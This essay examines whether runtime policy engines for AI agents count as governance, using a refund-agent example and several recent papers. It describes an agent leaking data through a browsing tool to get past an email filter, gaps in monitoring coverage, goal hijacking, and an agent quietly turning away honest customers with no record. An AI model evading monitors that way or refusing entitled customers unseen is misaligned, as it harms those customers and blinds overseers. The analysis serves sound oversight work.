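Turning a written rule into code can change it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the language customers use to write these rules, gives an example in which the written requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less" but the code, missing one character, allows only amounts below $500. The engine would enforce the code as written and refuse a refund of exactly $500.

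The rule also covers only the tool it names. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, distinguishes what a system can do from what its rules cover, and argues that the two rarely match. In his example, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data, but the agent leaks the data by putting it in a web address and opening that address with its browsing tool. The refund agent might likewise be able to issue a $500 voucher through a tool that the $200 rule doesn't mention.

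McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, calculates how such gaps add up. If monitoring covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of *n* actions falls outside it is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The formula assumes that each action independently has a 1% chance of falling into the gap, so the chance that at least one does is 63% after 100 actions. A refund agent that only pays refunds might never reach the gap, while one manipulated by a fraudster might reach it immediately.

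He proposes building the system so that the agent can only request actions and a single gate carries them out. He bases this on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour will comply with a given policy. The gate avoids this problem because it only checks whether each request is permitted, which a computer can always do for a rule such as whether 240 is more than 200, and it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

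Some controls are less exact. Microsoft's toolkit uses a classifier to detect when someone has hijacked an agent's goal, which requires a judgement about meaning. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) cites a test in which leading models without special safeguards caught fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on the web.

### What the $200 rule leaves open

The engine can enforce a limit of $20, $200 or $2,000 equally well, so someone has to choose the amount. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds a month, of which 50 are above $200 and 150 are between $100 and $200. Lowering the limit from $200 to $100 would give the manager 150 more cases to review. If those refunds average $150 and 2% of them are wrong, the extra reviews would save at most 3 × $150 = $450 a month. At 15 minutes per case, they would take 37.5 hours. The shop has good reason to stay at $200, but this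 calculation, like the refund controller's formula, leaves out the honest customers who have to wait.

Someone also has to decide who may change the number. AWS's software translates rules written in plain English into code, so compliance teams can write and check them without programming. This makes the rules easier to inspect, but it also lets more people change them. Engineers can require two people to approve each change, but the shop must decide which two. It must also decide who may switch the engine to the mode that records violations without blocking them. AWS offers this mode for testing, but a sales director could ask for it during the Christmas rush, and the $200 limit would then stay in the rule without being enforced. Rubinlake's technology-assessment page *Agent Governance Toolkit* predicts that most teams will have more trouble with who owns the rules than with the engine.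 This is one adviser's opinion, but it fits this example.

If the manager turns down the $240 refund, the engine still has a record of the request. But if the agent decides that the customer has no claim, it never sends a request, so the engine has nothing to check and the customer may not appear in its records at all. The agent could turn away hundreds of honest customers in a month while the log showed no errors. The shop would need a separate record of refusals and a person with the power to overrule the agent.

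When something goes wrong, the log can show which rule let a payment through or who approved it. It doesn't determine whether the shop absorbs the loss or claims it back from the software vendor, or how soon a wrongly refused customer gets the money.

### What the researchers claim

The research papers are more careful than the product pages. Koch, an independent researcher, distinguishes a governance objective, such as accountability, from the controls that serve it and from the evidence that they worked. He proposes writing every control as a list of seven parts, which for the refund rule could look like this:

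| Part of the control | Refund rule |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The refund agent |
| Action | Pay a refund |
| What it affects | The shop's money |
| Condition | The amount is above $200 |
| Decision | Escalate to the support manager |
| Evidence | A signed record of the request and the approval |
| Accountable owner | The head of customer support |

According to AWS, a rule in its language permits or forbids an action and specifies who the rule applies to, which gateway it covers and under what conditions. The service also keeps a log. Of Koch's seven parts, only the accountable owner is missing. Filling in a name wouldn't make that person accountable, but the directors could see from a blank that they had not yet appointed anyone.

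Koch also rates how well software can enforce different requirements while an agent runs. For an agent that buys supplies for a company, he gives a high rating to a rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval, because the rule is exact and the software can check the amount in advance. He gives a low rating to the requirement that the ranking of suppliers be fair, explainable and contestable. He assigns that requirement to the design of the ranking, to audits and to human review.

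McCann leaves accountability, contestability, legitimacy and democratic participation outside his scope. He calls his mechanism necessary but not sufficient for good governance, and warns that a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". But he goes further in his abstract, where he presents the match between capabilities and rules as the test for "any AI governance system". The refund agent would pass that test once every tool went through the gate, even if nobody had authority to set the $200 limit. McCann uses "governance theater" to mean rules for actions that a system can't perform, such as a limit on bank transfers for an agent without access to a bank. Relabelling is a different fault, because the $200 rule controls payments that the agent can make.

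In contrast, Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, treats governance itself as a control problem. His framework has six layers, in which software measures how an AI system affects people and triggers a correction when a measurement crosses a threshold. One measurement is the share of decisions that people still meaningfully review:

autonomy = 1 − (decisions without meaningful review ÷ all decisions)

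If a hospital's triage system makes 250 of 1,000 decisions without such review, the score is 0.75. Basir's illustrative minimum is 0.80, so the system would raise an alert.

He keeps institutions in the top layer, so his use of control theory adds measurements to them without replacing them. An independent board sets the thresholds and can order the hospital to return to an earlier version of the system, a council represents affected people, and an officer handles appeals. His formula for this layer turns alerts into actions but has no term for who sits on the board or who can remove its members. He covers some of this in prose and warns that without capable regulators, trained auditors and procedures for appeal, even a well-monitored system may end in "symbolic compliance".

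In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) state that they use governance "in an operational sense". They mean a layer that decides whether to allow, block, defer or escalate an agent's proposed behaviour, and that manages corrections to those decisions. They consider principles and organisational responsibilities necessary, but note that these don't specify how a running system should react to a new kind of failure.

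The paper's demonstration shows what the narrow definition leaves out. An assistant drafts replies to patients, and a separate evaluator scores each draft for safety. Of 15 test cases, the system at first allowed six and escalated nine. After two updates to the evaluator and its rules, it allowed nine, blocked six and escalated none. The paper presents this as evidence that the update process works and makes no claim about medical safety. A hospital would also have to decide whether the software should settle every case or leave some to someone else, and who would be the "governance authority" to which the paper assigns the underlying norms.

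The criticism that runtime controls are being relabelled as governance does not fit any of the four papers well. Koch and McCann distinguish enforcement from the rest of governance, Basir includes the institutions, and Malomgré and Simoens state that they use "governance" in a narrower sense. The criticism fits Microsoft's sentence about installing governance much better, because a developer can run the command and configure the rules without anyone having decided who is responsible for the agent.

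### How the label could mislead

A board that has bought a "governance toolkit" may believe that it has dealt with governance. Suppose a director asks who is responsible for the refund agent, and the head of technology shows her a dashboard with 50 active rules and a full log. The dashboard doesn't show who is responsible, but the directors may mistake it for an answer and move on without appointing anyone to hear complaints.

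In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes a similar danger with approvals and audit trails. A company may approve a tool to summarise documents and later use it to rank them, while the paperwork still refers to the original purpose. Accountability can then "survive on paper while losing much of its content". She is writing about company procedure, but the point also applies to policy engines. If the shop later lets its agent cancel subscriptions, the $200 rule will still work but won't address the new risk.

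The label may also affect what companies fund. A team that writes rules can report how many it has written and how many requests those rules blocked, while a complaints officer has less to count. If both compete for the same "AI governance" budget, the shop may hire another engineer and leave the complaints to the agent. Koch's ratings suggest that fairness and the right to challenge a decision would suffer, because software enforces that requirement worst.

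People also confuse controlling an agent with holding it accountable. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that blocking or retraining an agent doesn't hold it accountable, because it has no career or professional standing to lose and the consequences fall on people and organisations.

### The case for calling it governance

A written policy doesn't govern unless it is enforced. Uber banned operators from using phones but seldom watched the recordings that would have shown them breaking the rule. Koch argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its AI agent lacks meaningful controls. An agent can act thousands of times before a committee meets, so a limit on its individual actions can prevent harm only if the software enforces it.

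DeBardeleben reaches a similar conclusion about legal liability. He accepts that companies often need to be held liable, but argues that liability must lead to preventive controls that operate before an agent acts, because otherwise it takes effect mainly after the failure.

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that software regulates people's behaviour much as law does. If a shop's handbook promises automatic refunds up to $300 but its code stops at $200, customers get automatic refunds only up to $200. On this view, writing the rules for a policy engine is governance, just as writing the handbook is.

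*The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that software engineers increasingly work on policies, escalation rules and organisational routines as well as code. Its model places these on a spectrum from code to institutional legitimacy. The paper treats legitimacy as a constraint on engineering that engineers shape less directly.

This reply refutes the view that runtime controls have nothing to do with governance. Enforcement is part of governance, and for a fast-acting agent it may be the part that most companies lack. But Lessig's argument is also a reason to ask who writes the code and whom it serves. If the $200 in the code is the real policy, it matters even more who chose that figure and how a customer can challenge it. The reply's points would still hold if a vendor called its product "policy enforcement for agents" instead of "AI governance".

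### Earlier charges and the evidence of harm

Critics made similar complaints about ethics and safety before they made them about governance. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, accused industry of "ethics washing", or cultivating ethical debates to delay effective regulation. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues used "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in a model's general abilities as progress in safety. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability, so a developer could raise its scores just by building a more capable model.

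Calling a policy engine "governance" is a milder fault than either. A vague ethical principle may change nothing, whereas the $200 rule does stop payments. The label is misleading only because it suggests that the company has settled more than it has.

The works discussed here don't measure how often that happens or what harm it does. Erpenbach's article is an opinion piece without data, and Koch's is a position paper. Microsoft's and AWS's pages show that vendors use the word "governance", but not that any buyer misunderstood it. Developers who install a policy engine may know exactly what it does.

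The evidence is better that harm comes from unsettled authority than from the label on the software. OpenAI described its sandbox as a security measure, and its staff still let a run continue after an alert in June 2026. To isolate the label's effect, researchers could show one group of directors a product labelled "agent governance" and another group the same product labelled "access control", then ask each group who in their company would hear an appeal.

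### A test for relabelling

A buyer, director or regulator can test a claim of governance by picking one rule and asking about it. For the refund agent, the answers could sound like this:

| Question | Answer about the software | Answer about governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the limit? | The engine enforces $200. | The directors chose it in March, after seeing figures on wrong refunds and waiting times. |
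| Who can change it? | Authorised users can edit the rule. | The head of support can, if the finance director also signs. |
| Where does a refused customer go? | The engine logs every blocked request. | A complaints officer can overrule the agent and the manager. |
| Who outside can check? | The dashboard has a full audit trail. | The consumer authority can demand the log and the record of refusals. |
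| Who answers for errors? | The kill switch stops the agent. | The shop repays the customer, and the head of support reports the losses to the directors. |

A company that can answer only the questions about its software, even truthfully, is relabelling runtime controls as governance if it claims to have governed the agent. A vendor can't answer for its customers, so Microsoft or AWS should be judged on whether its sales material tells buyers that they must supply the other answers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework passes in part, since it names the companies responsible for complying with the law.

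A company can also give impressive answers without having a working control, so the questioner should ask to see the last refund that the rule stopped. If the rule has never stopped one, there may have been no refund over $200, or someone may have left the engine in its record-only mode. The questioner can find out which by having the shop send a test refund request for $201.
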